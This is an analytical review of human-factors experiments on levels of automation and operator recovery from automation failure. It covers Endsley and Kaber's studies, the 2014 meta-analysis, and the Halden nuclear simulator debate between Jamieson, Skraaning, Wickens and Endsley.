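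A further question is whether people need to act at all or only need the right information. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, through which a person acts on a system, from an information loop, through which a person learns what it is doing, and reads Endsley and Kiris as concerned mainly with the second. If that is right, a good display might work as well as partial control. The pilot of the 747 needed to know about the engine, and perhaps did not need to be flying by hand. But the people in the navigation experiment apparently had the basic facts and still understood less, so for them information was not enough unless they also had to use it.

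### Ten ways to divide a task

Endsley and Kaber then studied which parts of a task people should keep. They published the experiment as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), though its results had already appeared in Kaber and Endsley (1997). Their scheme has four functions: monitoring the situation, proposing options, choosing one and carrying it out. The person monitors alone at the first level, the computer monitors alone at the last, and they share the monitoring at every level in between. The table shows who performs the other three functions.

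| Level | Proposes options | Chooses | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
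| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Automation does not increase steadily along the list. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts helping to propose options, but the person again helps carry them out. From level 6 to level 7, the computer takes over all the proposing, but the person gets the whole choice back. Level 8 partly reverses this. The rules for degree of automation cannot rank levels 3 and 4 against each other. The 2014 meta-analysis included this experiment, although it reports that none of its experiments required such a comparison.

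Thirty students tried to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The boxes moved at different speeds, and there were always too many to clear. Students were rewarded for each box they cleared and penalised for each one that got through, so they had to plan which to clear. Each student did two trials with failures, for a total of sixty, or an average of six for each level of automation. With so few trials, only fairly large differences between levels were likely to show up.

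While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped carry out their choices but they still did all the planning. When the automation stopped, students who had been using batch processing or automated decision making took longer to recover and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Both kinds of automation had let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to clear. Kaber and Endsley thought these students were concentrating on what to do next and overlooked what was happening now, including that the computer had stopped.

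The batch processing result doesn't fit well with the idea that activity alone protects people. Students using batch processing proposed every option and made every choice, but they had stopped clearing boxes by hand, the one task the failure suddenly required. Batch processing is also near the bottom of the scale, so the result doesn't fit the lumberjack effect very well either. Across all ten levels, the meta-analysis found practically no relation between the degree of automation and recovery.

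The failures were also far more frequent than most operators would see. In each of these trials the students worked by hand for three minutes out of ten, which kept them in practice, and after the first few interruptions they had good reason to expect another. The experiment is therefore better evidence about switching between two ways of working than about the surprise of a rare failure.

Students also dealt with fewer boxes when they and the computer both proposed options than when either did so alone, which is awkward for this view. Kaber and Endsley suggested that proposing options had overloaded the students. But students also proposed all the options at levels 2 and 3, where they did best, so the extra work of comparing their own ideas with the computer's seems a likelier cause. However, the fewest boxes were missed at levels 7 and 8, and at level 8 both parties proposed options. The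 choice of level therefore depends on whether output or avoiding missed boxes matters more.

The results for awareness are even harder to reconcile with the navigation experiment. Understanding was again the only part of situation awareness that differed significantly, but this time it was better when the computer made or shared the choice. At these levels (6, 8, 9 and 10, which include full automation), students understood the situation better than they did under manual control or at the other automated levels. Kaber and Endsley explained that students who had to plan, choose and monitor had little time left to take in the boxes.

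Taking decisions away from people had apparently reduced their understanding in one experiment and improved it in the other. The difference between the two tasks may explain why. Making a decision gives people a reason to connect the facts if they have time to think, but it takes time they need for looking if they are already struggling to keep up. If so, a designer has to know how busy the operator will be before deciding whether another task will help. Endsley and Kaber did not test this explanation by changing the pace, so it remains a guess.

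### Telerobots and the timing of automation

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied the question with telerobots, which people control from a distance. The table shows the taus that the 2014 meta-analysis gives for this experiment and three others by Endsley, Kaber and their colleagues. A negative tau for workload is favorable because it means that workload fell as automation increased.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Subjective workload | Situation awareness |
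|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 1995 | none | −.84 | 0 | −.84 |
| Coloured boxes, 1999 | +.64 | +.03 | +.80 | +.60 |
| Telerobot, 2000 | +.32 | −.41 | −.78 | −.63 |
| Level and timing, 2004 | +.60 | 0 | −.60 | +.26 |

The telerobot experiment follows the lumberjack pattern on every measure. More automation went with somewhat better routine performance and lower workload, but less awareness and poorer recovery. The figures don't rule out that an intermediate level did nearly as well as the highest level in routine operation and nearly as well as manual control after a failure.

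Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, asked whether how much the computer does matters more than how often it does it. People did a main task while monitoring a secondary one. The computer helped with the main task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and people did it by hand for the rest. The experimenters compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control.

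*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* gives more details of what seems to be the same experiment. Thirty people took part, the secondary task was watching gauges, and the five levels of automation ran from batch processing through shared control, blended decision making and supervisory control to full automation.

The level of automation mattered most for performance on the main task and for awareness, while its timing mattered most for workload and for monitoring the gauges. People monitored the gauges better when the computer handled the main task for longer, presumably because they had more attention to spare. The effect of the level also depended on the timing. Batch processing gave the best performance overall, but not when combined with the longest period of automation.

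The low level of automation produced the best performance on the main task. The intermediate levels produced the highest awareness, but not lower workload. Kaber and Endsley considered the results supportive of intermediate levels, and the awareness results do support them. But the argument for keeping people involved assumes that greater awareness leads to better performance, and in this study higher awareness did not come with better performance. Recovery after the automation stopped showed no trend with the degree of automation.

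Two of the values in the table seem to conflict with what the experimenters reported. The +.60 for routine performance in 2004 means that performance mostly rose with automation, but Kaber and Endsley wrote that performance was best at the low level. Combining several measures might explain this difference. The +.80 for workload in 1999 means that students found the work harder with more automation, but Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer made the choices, which it did mostly at the higher levels. If that sign is reversed by mistake, the pooled result for workload in 2014 becomes −.38 instead of −.24, and is significant even with a two-tailed test.

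### What counts as intermediate

The experiments use "intermediate" for quite different arrangements. In the navigation task, the middle levels differ in who has the final say over a single decision, with the computer suggesting, asking for consent or waiting for a veto. The middle levels of the ten-level scheme differ in which functions the person and the computer each perform. A person who vetoes a route and a person who picks a box for the computer to clear are both at intermediate levels, but they do different work and would have to take over different functions if the computer failed.

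Batch processing resembles the autopilot modes in which a pilot sets a speed, heading or altitude and the aircraft holds it. Kaber and Endsley counted it among the "low-intermediate" levels in 1997, but it was the low level in the 2004 experiment. Its good routine performance is therefore evidence for intermediate automation under the 1997 label, but evidence that low automation works better than intermediate automation under the 2004 label.

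The middle levels also differed in their advantages. In the box task, levels 2 and 3 were best for the number of boxes dealt with, levels 7 and 8 for the number missed, and levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 for understanding. Only level 8 was among the best on two of these measures, and it was one of the two levels that slowed recovery. A designer advised to "choose an intermediate level" could pick almost any of these and get very different results.

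In the research, the function a person keeps matters more than the system's level of automation. Endsley's later work partly reflects this. *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treats the level of automation, which function to automate, and when to automate it as separate choices, and allows the level for a given task to change as needs change.

### Whether the trade-off rules out a middle course

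The 2014 meta-analysis counts against the claim that people generally recover best at an intermediate level of automation, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that such a level can be a good compromise. An intermediate level may reduce performance after a failure and still be worth choosing because full automation reduces it much more.

The navigation experiment shows that ranks can do little to settle whether people should keep part of the control. Its value for recovery, −.84, is the second most negative in the 2014 analysis, so it counts there as strong evidence that more automation does more harm. Yet the same experiment is a main source of the case for intermediate levels. With five conditions, a value of −.84 arises only if three neighbouring levels tie and the rest fall in order. If the lowest three tie, people can accept suggestions, and even let the computer act with their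 consent, without measurably worse recovery, which would support a middle course. If the highest three tie, acting by consent is already as harmful as full automation, which would count heavily against a middle course.

To choose between two systems, a designer also needs to know how often they fail and how much the difference matters. Let *b* be what the more automated system gains on each job that goes well, *c* the extra harm it causes when it fails, and *p* the probability of failure on each job. If both systems fail equally often, the intermediate one is better when:

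p × c > (1 − p) × b

Suppose full automation saves one minute on every successful job and fails once in a thousand jobs. The intermediate system is better only if a failure under full automation does extra harm equivalent to losing more than 999 minutes. That assumption may be easy to justify for an airliner and impossible to justify for a program that sorts letters, and *c* cannot be calculated from the taus.

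The two sides differ less in their practical advice than in how they state their positions. The 2014 analysts recommended that people stay involved to some extent in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery by hand is a serious concern. The box experiment supports their advice on carrying out actions, since the students who recovered worst were those who had handed over a queue of boxes to the computer. But it goes against their advice on choosing actions, because students understood more when the computer made or shared the choice, and nothing in the results suggests that making the choice themselves helped them to recover.

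## The view that levels of automation do not predict performance in complex work

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), question whether ranking systems from less to more automated is useful to designers. Both views described so far assume that it is. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that such rankings may help predict how people perform simple tasks, but they found little evidence that the level of automation predicts performance, workload or situation awareness in complex work, such as running a nuclear plant. They don't claim that automation is harmless in such work.

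### The few experiments with professionals

Only four of the eighteen experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. Calhoun and colleagues had military personnel route unmanned aircraft, a task outside their own field. Cummings and Mitchell tested military personnel with some relevant knowledge, Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a talk on why they lost faith in levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with two experiments from their own research programme. The table gives the rank correlations with the degree of automation, on the same −1 to +1 scale as the meta-analysis.

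| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Subjective workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military, outside their field | −.82 | none | none | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Military | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | +1 | none | none | none |
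| First nuclear procedure experiment | Mostly engineers | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second nuclear procedure experiment | Licensed operators | 0 | none | 0 | +1 |

Routine performance was the only outcome with solid support in 2014, but its values in these six experiments range from −.82 to +1. A designer who relied on the results from students could not have known whether more automation would help the people in these experiments. There is much less evidence on failure, since only two of the six experiments have a value for return-to-manual performance, and both values are zero.

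The zeros should be read with care because the ranking method treats any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie. In 2024, Mica Endsley reexamined three of the original papers and pointed to trends in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. Calhoun's six participants were slower with more automation when it was unreliable (p = .16). Cummings and Mitchell had three people in each condition and found worse performance with high automation (p = .07). Metzger and Parasuraman's twenty controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = .14). Endsley adds that the controllers did better with the aid when it worked (p = .01) and that nobody measured their awareness, although the table has a zero for both.

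Experiments this small would miss most real effects, so their null results are weak evidence that no effect exists. The trends are also weak evidence of an effect, and they do not refute the complaint that researchers were offering designers of complex systems a prediction that hardly anyone had tested on the people who operate those systems.

### Ranking a whole control room

Assigning a level to one aid that does one job is fairly easy, but a nuclear plant has several kinds of automatic device working at once. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous at that moment. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within their normal operating range, and protections keep them within safety-critical limits. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

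In 1998, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme based at IFE, prepared six realistic simulator scenarios. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified each scenario as high or low in automation. The researchers let the amount of automation vary along with the work because they thought separating the two would make the experiment artificial. This made the results hard to interpret, since any difference between the high- and low-automation scenarios could have come from other differences in the work.

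Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to rescue the experiment by deriving the classification from what the devices had done. For each scenario they had data on how many devices of each kind were involved, how long these were active, and how often and how long operators had done the work by hand. One index subtracted the number of manual activities from the number of automatic ones, and another did the same with their durations. Others combined counts and durations or ignored the manual work. The indexes gave different results, none matched the experts' classification, and a suitable formula could produce almost any classification.

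Suppose three controllers run for an hour each in one scenario, and twenty interlocks act for a few seconds each in another. The second scenario is more automated by number of devices, but the first is more automated by total running time.

Jamieson and Skraaning wondered whether a level of automation is an abstraction with no root in reality. The reanalysis supports the narrower claim that nobody has a sound way to combine unlike devices into a single level for a whole situation. The degree of automation was designed to rank versions of a system that do the same task. Jamieson and Skraaning ranked versions of one aid this way in their own procedure experiments, using the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed. Designers run into difficulty when they try to apply a result about one aid to a plant with many.

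### Levels in cockpits and on drilling rigs

Airlines have had the same difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report by a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had first written policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After some experience, several of them concluded that no such hierarchy existed. A pilot can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer independently and in many combinations, so it makes little sense to rank one combination above another. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

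Oil drillers were even less interested in levels of automation. A technical group of petroleum engineers had spent five or six meetings reviewing Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Endsley and Kaber's. At a 2014 workshop, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone there found levels useful, and nobody did. Chapman said the group considered the idea an abstraction that was not fit for purpose.

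These cases show that levels can be awkward for writing policies and designing equipment, but the cases are not evidence about how people cope with failures. An airline might drop levels from its manuals because pilots found them confusing, even if pilots who used more automation recovered worse from failures.

The car industry, by contrast, adopted a six-level scale for driving automation. David Kaber, who had helped to develop the ten-level scheme, took this as a sign that levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the scale leaves out emergency braking and lane keeping, which also intervene in how a car moves. They thought the scale might fare no better with experience than the airlines' hierarchies had.

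### Whether a better scale would help

In a 2018 position paper, Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given conflicting results, that many of them were too artificial, and that the models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep levels, because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to give designers. He proposed a more detailed set of levels, supported by better experiments.

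Jamieson and Skraaning agreed about the problem but rejected the proposed solution. In 1951, Paul Fitts and his colleagues had listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, hoping designers would divide tasks accordingly. To use such a list, designers need a great deal of data on human performance in conditions like those of the new system. In 1985, one reviewer wrote that such data did not exist and probably never would. A more detailed scale needs even more data. Jamieson and Skraaning think that if decades of hard work have not produced reliable predictions, the concept is as likely to be at fault as a lack of data.

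They count those decades of failure from Fitts's list, which makes 65 years. That is a little unfair, since the ten-level scale dates from 1978 and the experiments in the meta-analysis from 1990 onwards. But the age of an idea matters less than whether it helps answer designers' questions. When they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represented all the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

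They offer no replacement for levels of automation and say that critics don't need one. This is reasonable if levels mislead designers, who would then be better off without them. It is less reasonable if levels are only imprecise, because someone designing a control room still has to decide what the machine will do.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods had made a more basic objection in 2002. They argued that automation changes the work people do, whereas a scale of levels encourages designers to think of a task as a fixed amount of work, part of which they can hand to a machine without changing the rest. They likened dividing up work this way to saying "abracadabra". The engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013) makes a similar point about computer systems. The tasks a computer takes over can almost never be done in isolation from those left to people, who have to keep up with the pace the computer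 sets.

A document from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes such a change. With a computer-based procedure system, a shift supervisor could see plant readings directly and had to ask the other operators for them less often. Those operators also had better alarm and information displays, so they could monitor the plant more broadly. A crew whose members look at different sources may catch more of each other's errors. A level of automation describes what the system did for the supervisor, but not how the other operators' jobs changed.

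This does not prove that levels have no predictive value. Parasuraman and colleagues also said that automation changes what people do, and they still proposed their stages and levels. People's work might change in much the same way each time a machine takes over more of it, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### The experiments on automated procedures

Nuclear plant operators do much of their work by following written procedures. A computerised procedure system displays the steps, tracks the operator's place in them and, in more automated versions, checks conditions or carries out steps itself. Two experiments from 2002 varied how much of this the computer did.

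The first took place in a simulator owned by the French electricity company EDF. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, F(2,10) = 6.80, p = .014. The degree of automation had no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. At first sight, this is what one would expect if automation brings its benefits without the predicted drawbacks.

Jamieson and Skraaning list several reasons for caution. The participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators (although the talk's summary table calls them licensed operators), they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the procedure system. The original report had also called for more sensitive measures. If every participant worked in every condition, the F test's degrees of freedom correspond to three conditions and six participants. A null result from so small a sample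 is compatible with no harm or with considerable harm.

The second experiment, in Halden's own simulator, set off the debate. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* as a test of the lumberjack effect, though the experimenters had not originally planned it as one. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked with four degrees of procedure automation, the lowest of which was manual.

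Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed sixteen pilot valves and checked that the relief valves followed. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew could shut off the flow by closing a block valve on the same line. A disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a pump, then made the relief system open again. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly, or the plant would cool too fast and lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief system once more. The experimenters randomly assigned four variants of the scenario, with different stuck valves and disturbances, to the four degrees of automation.

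The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Measured situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. However, operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

When all four degrees of automation are compared, the statistical evidence is stronger for the operators' complaints than for the gain in awareness. The awareness result is borderline (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05), and the degree of automation accounted for about 11 per cent of the relevant variation. Jamieson and Skraaning report 30 per cent, but that figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the four degrees (p = .01), which is more sensitive if the rise is in fact steady. In the comparison of all four degrees, the figures are 41 per cent for the operators'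 ratings of cooperation (F = 14.69) and 20 per cent for their ratings of out-of-the-loop trouble (F = 5.12).

The +1 for awareness in the earlier table also looks too high. Under the meta-analysis's rules, four conditions get +1 only if each differs significantly from the other three. With the usual error term, that would require an F of at least 13.

### The start-up experiment of 2009

In 2009, Halden's researchers gave crews automation that did far more than a procedure system does. The automation took the plant from a cold start to half power and did basic monitoring. The role of the operators, who had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, was to help when a system failed. If high automation puts people out of the loop, it should have done so here.

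To find signs that operators had dropped out of the loop, the researchers checked for lost awareness and poor task performance, reviewed video and simulator logs, and interviewed the operators afterwards. A process expert also watched each crew and pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to be out of the loop. Of 144 cases, specialists judged 127 to be in the loop and 17 to be probably out of it. After examining the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

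This counts against the idea that highly automated plants quickly and obviously leave professional operators lost. But no crew worked with less automation for comparison, so it does not show that the level of automation makes no difference. The researchers also varied the displays, the staffing and the difficulty of the scenarios at the same time. Even a rare problem can matter in a nuclear plant, and the true rate could be as high as about 2 per cent even if none of the 144 cases was a genuine problem and all were independent.

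### Whether the right thing failed

Wickens and colleagues replied that the second procedure experiment had tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the procedure system did not break down. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the aid itself to disappear, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical problem. If an aid helps people manage faults and does not fail, a more automated version might well help them more.

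Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the stuck valve also stopped the aid. The procedure system could not go on to the next step because the relief system did not meet the conditions for it. They argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly, since real automation often goes wrong because of something it depends on. Endsley rejects their conclusions but agreed on this point and thought the failure was representative of many real ones.

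Both sides have a case, because the scenario contained two problems. When the procedure halted during the valve test, the crews lost some support, and those with the most automation had the most support to lose. When the relief system opened again later, the crews had to recognise what was happening and close the block valve, and their level of automation might not have affected how well they did this. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves put the null result under routine performance in their 2018 table and their talk, leaving return-to-manual performance blank, but treated it as failure performance in the 2020 article. If they could not settle which it was, the experiment is a poor basis for rejecting a prediction about failure.

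A cleaner test of this view is possible, and a 2016 pilot study at a training simulator was a first step. Researchers made a procedure system lose its automatic evaluation of steps, its place-keeping or all its functions, to explore how operators would respond and to find topics for later research.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the 2020 article had no measure of routine performance, even though the lumberjack effect is a claim about a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. The omission matters mainly for the weaker reading of the effect, that people drop further from their routine level. Testing the more serious reading requires only a comparison of performance after the failure. But a routine measure would also have shown whether the more automated versions changed the crews' work enough to help. If they did not, there was little reason to expect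 them to worsen performance after the failure.

### Whether the operators understood more

The awareness result depends on a questionnaire that operators filled in after each scenario. They rated how important each of eight plant parameters had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Experts had decided beforehand which parameters mattered, and the researchers scored each answer by whether it agreed with the experts.

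Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The usual tests of awareness measure whether operators know the current state of the equipment, which seems more relevant to catching a fault. Wickens and colleagues also suspected that the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Endsley called the questionnaire unvalidated and added that, by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they had not understood during it. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, doubted that such ratings could capture the real-time awareness people need to monitor automation, though he acknowledged that stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions is often impractical.

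In their 2024 reply, Jamieson and Skraaning said that no measure of awareness has been sufficiently validated for process control, so the criticism would apply to any of them. They had avoided freezing the simulator because doing so might disturb the crews. The questionnaire was based on an earlier Halden method that tracked whether operators were looking at the relevant displays. In two studies, scores from that method had correlated at about −.5 with a freeze-and-ask test for nuclear control rooms. The valve problem also recurred throughout the scenario, so the operators were not trying to recall a single event.

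The correlation supports the eye-tracking method that the questionnaire replaced, and supports the questionnaire only indirectly, at best. General knowledge could blur the differences between conditions but could not easily produce a steady rise, because each crew worked at all four degrees of automation and an operator's knowledge of the plant would hardly change from one scenario to the next. The questionnaire's timing is a more serious problem. If more automation left people confused for ten minutes and then gave them time to work things out, the questionnaire would record only the recovery.

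Jamieson and Skraaning also complained about a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted loose and indirect signs of awareness, including mistakes people made with the automation. They are right, and this weakens the evidence for the lumberjack effect without strengthening the evidence against it.

The two sides also disagree about what the operators said. Wickens and colleagues thought the reports of out-of-the-loop trouble deserved more weight because they bear directly on the question. Loft agreed, arguing that experts often know when an unexpected event would be more than they could handle. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lumberjack effect does not predict how operators feel, and that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation. Both explanations are possible, but the workload result that Jamieson and Skraaning count against the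 model is also a self-rating, so they cannot dismiss the other ratings simply for being subjective. A fair reading is that the crews noticed a problem that did not measurably affect their work in these scenarios.

### What eight crews can show

Eight crews is normal for this kind of research because licensed operators and full simulators are scarce. Converse (1995) also used eight teams of two operators to compare a computerised procedure system with paper. But eight crews is a small sample from which to conclude that something has no effect, as Wickens and colleagues objected.

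In the simplest design, eight crews each work in two conditions and the experimenter compares the two. The test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. If the average difference is .46 of that standard deviation, the test will detect it about one time in five. The delay that Griffiths and colleagues found among air traffic control students was similar in size to .46, although they measured it against the variation between people, which is not quite the same scale.

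Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They acknowledged that the original test may have had somewhat low power, added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and repeated the analysis. The enlarged analysis had a power of .94, and the degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70).

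This is their best reply, and Endsley did not address it in 2024. It makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely. However, the power of .94 is for detecting an effect of some assumed size, and the chance of missing a smaller one is greater. Using more scenarios also measures each crew better but does not add crews, so the result may depend on which crews took part. With a p value of .78, the data fit well with no effect, but they may fit a modest effect almost as well. The most useful figure would be a confidence interval for the delay in seconds, which an engineer could compare with the time available to close the valve.

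Loft recommended Bayesian statistics for this reason. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit the hypothesis of no effect with how well they fit a specified alternative, so it can provide evidence that there is no effect, not just fail to find one. Jamieson and Skraaning were wary because the result depends on what the researcher assumes about the likely size of the effect, though their own power calculation also depends on such an assumption.

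More scenarios would not restore surprise either, because, as Endsley noted, a crew that had met one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by another. The random order keeps this from favouring one degree of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning report that crews did not simply learn the solution. Some found the block valve, some tried less effective solutions and some never solved the problem. But Wickens expects people to do worst at the first failure, and each crew had only one first encounter with a stuck valve. With eight crews and four degrees of automation, that is an average of two first encounters for each degree.

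Experiments in simulators of this kind can reveal effects despite the noise. The ratings showed clear effects, and *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports benefits of better displays in a full nuclear simulator. If the degree of automation had strongly affected how crews handled the valve, the experiment would probably have shown it.

How much the null result matters also depends on how one interprets the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, which a few good counterexamples can refute. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes trouble more likely but doesn't always cause it. The 2014 data fit Endsley's reading better, because four of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance found no decline. But, as Jamieson and Skraaning argued, a tendency that may not appear in a given plant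 is less useful to the person designing it.

If both Halden procedure experiments were added to the 2014 analysis with a value of 0 for performance after a failure, the average would go from −.34 to −.28. The two-tailed p value would stay at about .06, because the two zeros would reduce the scatter as well as the average. For situation awareness, the values of 0 and +1 would take the average from −.29 to −.17 and the p value from .10 to about .33. Even if the +1 is really +.5, the p value would rise to about .19. The experiments therefore hardly affect the case that automation harms recovery, but they weaken the already uncertain case that it reduces awareness.

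Endsley also cited accidents, which involve experienced professionals using real equipment. She classified 58 per cent of a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving lost awareness or being out of the loop. This shows that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but not that it grows with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out failures in highly automated aircraft that the crew handled successfully and failures in simpler aircraft that the crew could not handle.

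### Newer simulator studies

Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) tested automated emergency procedures with students in a nuclear simulator. The computer either carried out steps after the student approved them or went ahead on its own unless something exceptional came up. With the more automated version, students felt more time pressure (28 against 19 out of 100) but responded faster to a secondary task. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two versions. Students using the less automated version reported a lower workload than students in an earlier study who did a similar procedure without automation (22 against 31), although the earlier students worked in crews of three. The study measured workload, trust and performance on the secondary task, so it has little bearing on recovery from failure.

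The NRC is studying whether results from students carry over to operators. Its Human Performance Test Facility runs experiments with novices and checks the findings with formerly licensed operators. This could narrow the dispute, because Jamieson and Skraaning's argument depends on a difference between simple and complex work, and nobody has measured that difference by giving both groups the same failures.

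Researchers at Halden have moved on from levels of automation. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes experiments in which single operators run a simulated small reactor while the automation works toward its own goals without detecting faults in the plant. The aim is to learn how such failures affect operators and what might help them. IFE (2024) listed a second experiment of this kind in the programme for a meeting in May 2025. These studies may reveal much about difficult failures, but they focus on the kind of failure, and their stated aims do not include comparing degrees of automation.

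The need for such a comparison is growing. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) notes that the builders of advanced reactors have economic reasons to automate more, and the testbed still uses the levels that Jamieson and Skraaning would drop. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish radiation safety authority (SSM), calls for more research on what people will do in highly automated plants, including those that operators run remotely or several at a time from one control room.

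## Whether the harm begins when the machine recommends actions

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues placed a "critical boundary" between support for analysing information and support for selecting an action. They concluded that automation's negative effects are most likely when a system crosses it. If they are right, designers need not worry equally about every increase in automation. For example, a hospital could automate diagnosis, and the risk would rise sharply only when the software began to suggest drugs.

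The lumberjack effect requires only that people recover somewhat worse from failures with each added degree of automation. To show that the harm begins when the machine recommends actions, experimenters have to find a larger drop in performance at the step from analyzing information to selecting an action than at other steps, which means comparing it with at least one of them. In experiments that made this comparison, the drop has often come at a different step.

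### Why choosing might matter

Onnasch and colleagues explain the boundary with the generation effect. In 1978 the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf had people either read word pairs, such as "rapid" and "fast", or see "rapid" with only the first letter of its partner and supply the rest. People remembered the words they supplied better than the words they read.

An operator who receives a recommendation only has to judge whether it is plausible, while one who must choose an action has to check the state of the plant and work out what each option would do in that state. That work gives the operator an understanding of the situation, which is useful if the automation then stops.

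This explanation goes well beyond the original finding. Slamecka and Graf measured memory for what people produced, so the nearest equivalent is a doctor who remembers better which drug they chose. The explanation also requires the doctor to remember the readings that led to the choice and keep up with them as they change. The results of Endsley and Kaber's box task count against it, since students understood more when the computer made or shared the choice.

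The explanation can be tested. It predicts that people's awareness should fall at the boundary along with their performance. It also predicts that a recommendation should cause the harm by itself, even if people still carry out every action by hand, because they no longer choose the actions.

### The six experiments behind the number

To test the boundary, Onnasch and colleagues picked out the six experiments with conditions on both sides of it. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people make decisions about aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell (2007) had military personnel supervise drones, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a simulated command task. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots flying in icy conditions.

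The other two studies came from Berlin and used the same simulated life-support system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids with manual work. Reichenbach and the same colleagues (2011) had earlier studied how people worked with two of these aids after a night without sleep.

For these six experiments, the analysts reported an average correlation of +.68 between the degree of automation and routine performance, compared with +.51 for all the experiments. For return-to-manual performance, they reported an average correlation of −.90, compared with −.34 for all the experiments. The table lists these averages with the individual values they published.

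| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury, 1990 | +.71 | none | none |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | +1 | none | none |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Rovira and colleagues, 2007 | +.84 | none | none |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, 2011 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues, 2012 | +.91 | −.82 | −.71 |
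| Average of these values | +.74 | −.91 | −.24 |
| Average the analysts reported | +.68 | −.90 | none |

The −.90 is the average of two experiments, not six. Both come from the laboratory of Onnasch and Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, and both used engineering students as participants. The analysts did not report a significance test for this subset. The one-tailed t test they used elsewhere would give a p value of about .03, but a test on two experiments from one laboratory means little.

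The published figure for routine performance does not match the table, where the six values average +.74. The figure slightly understates the benefit, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

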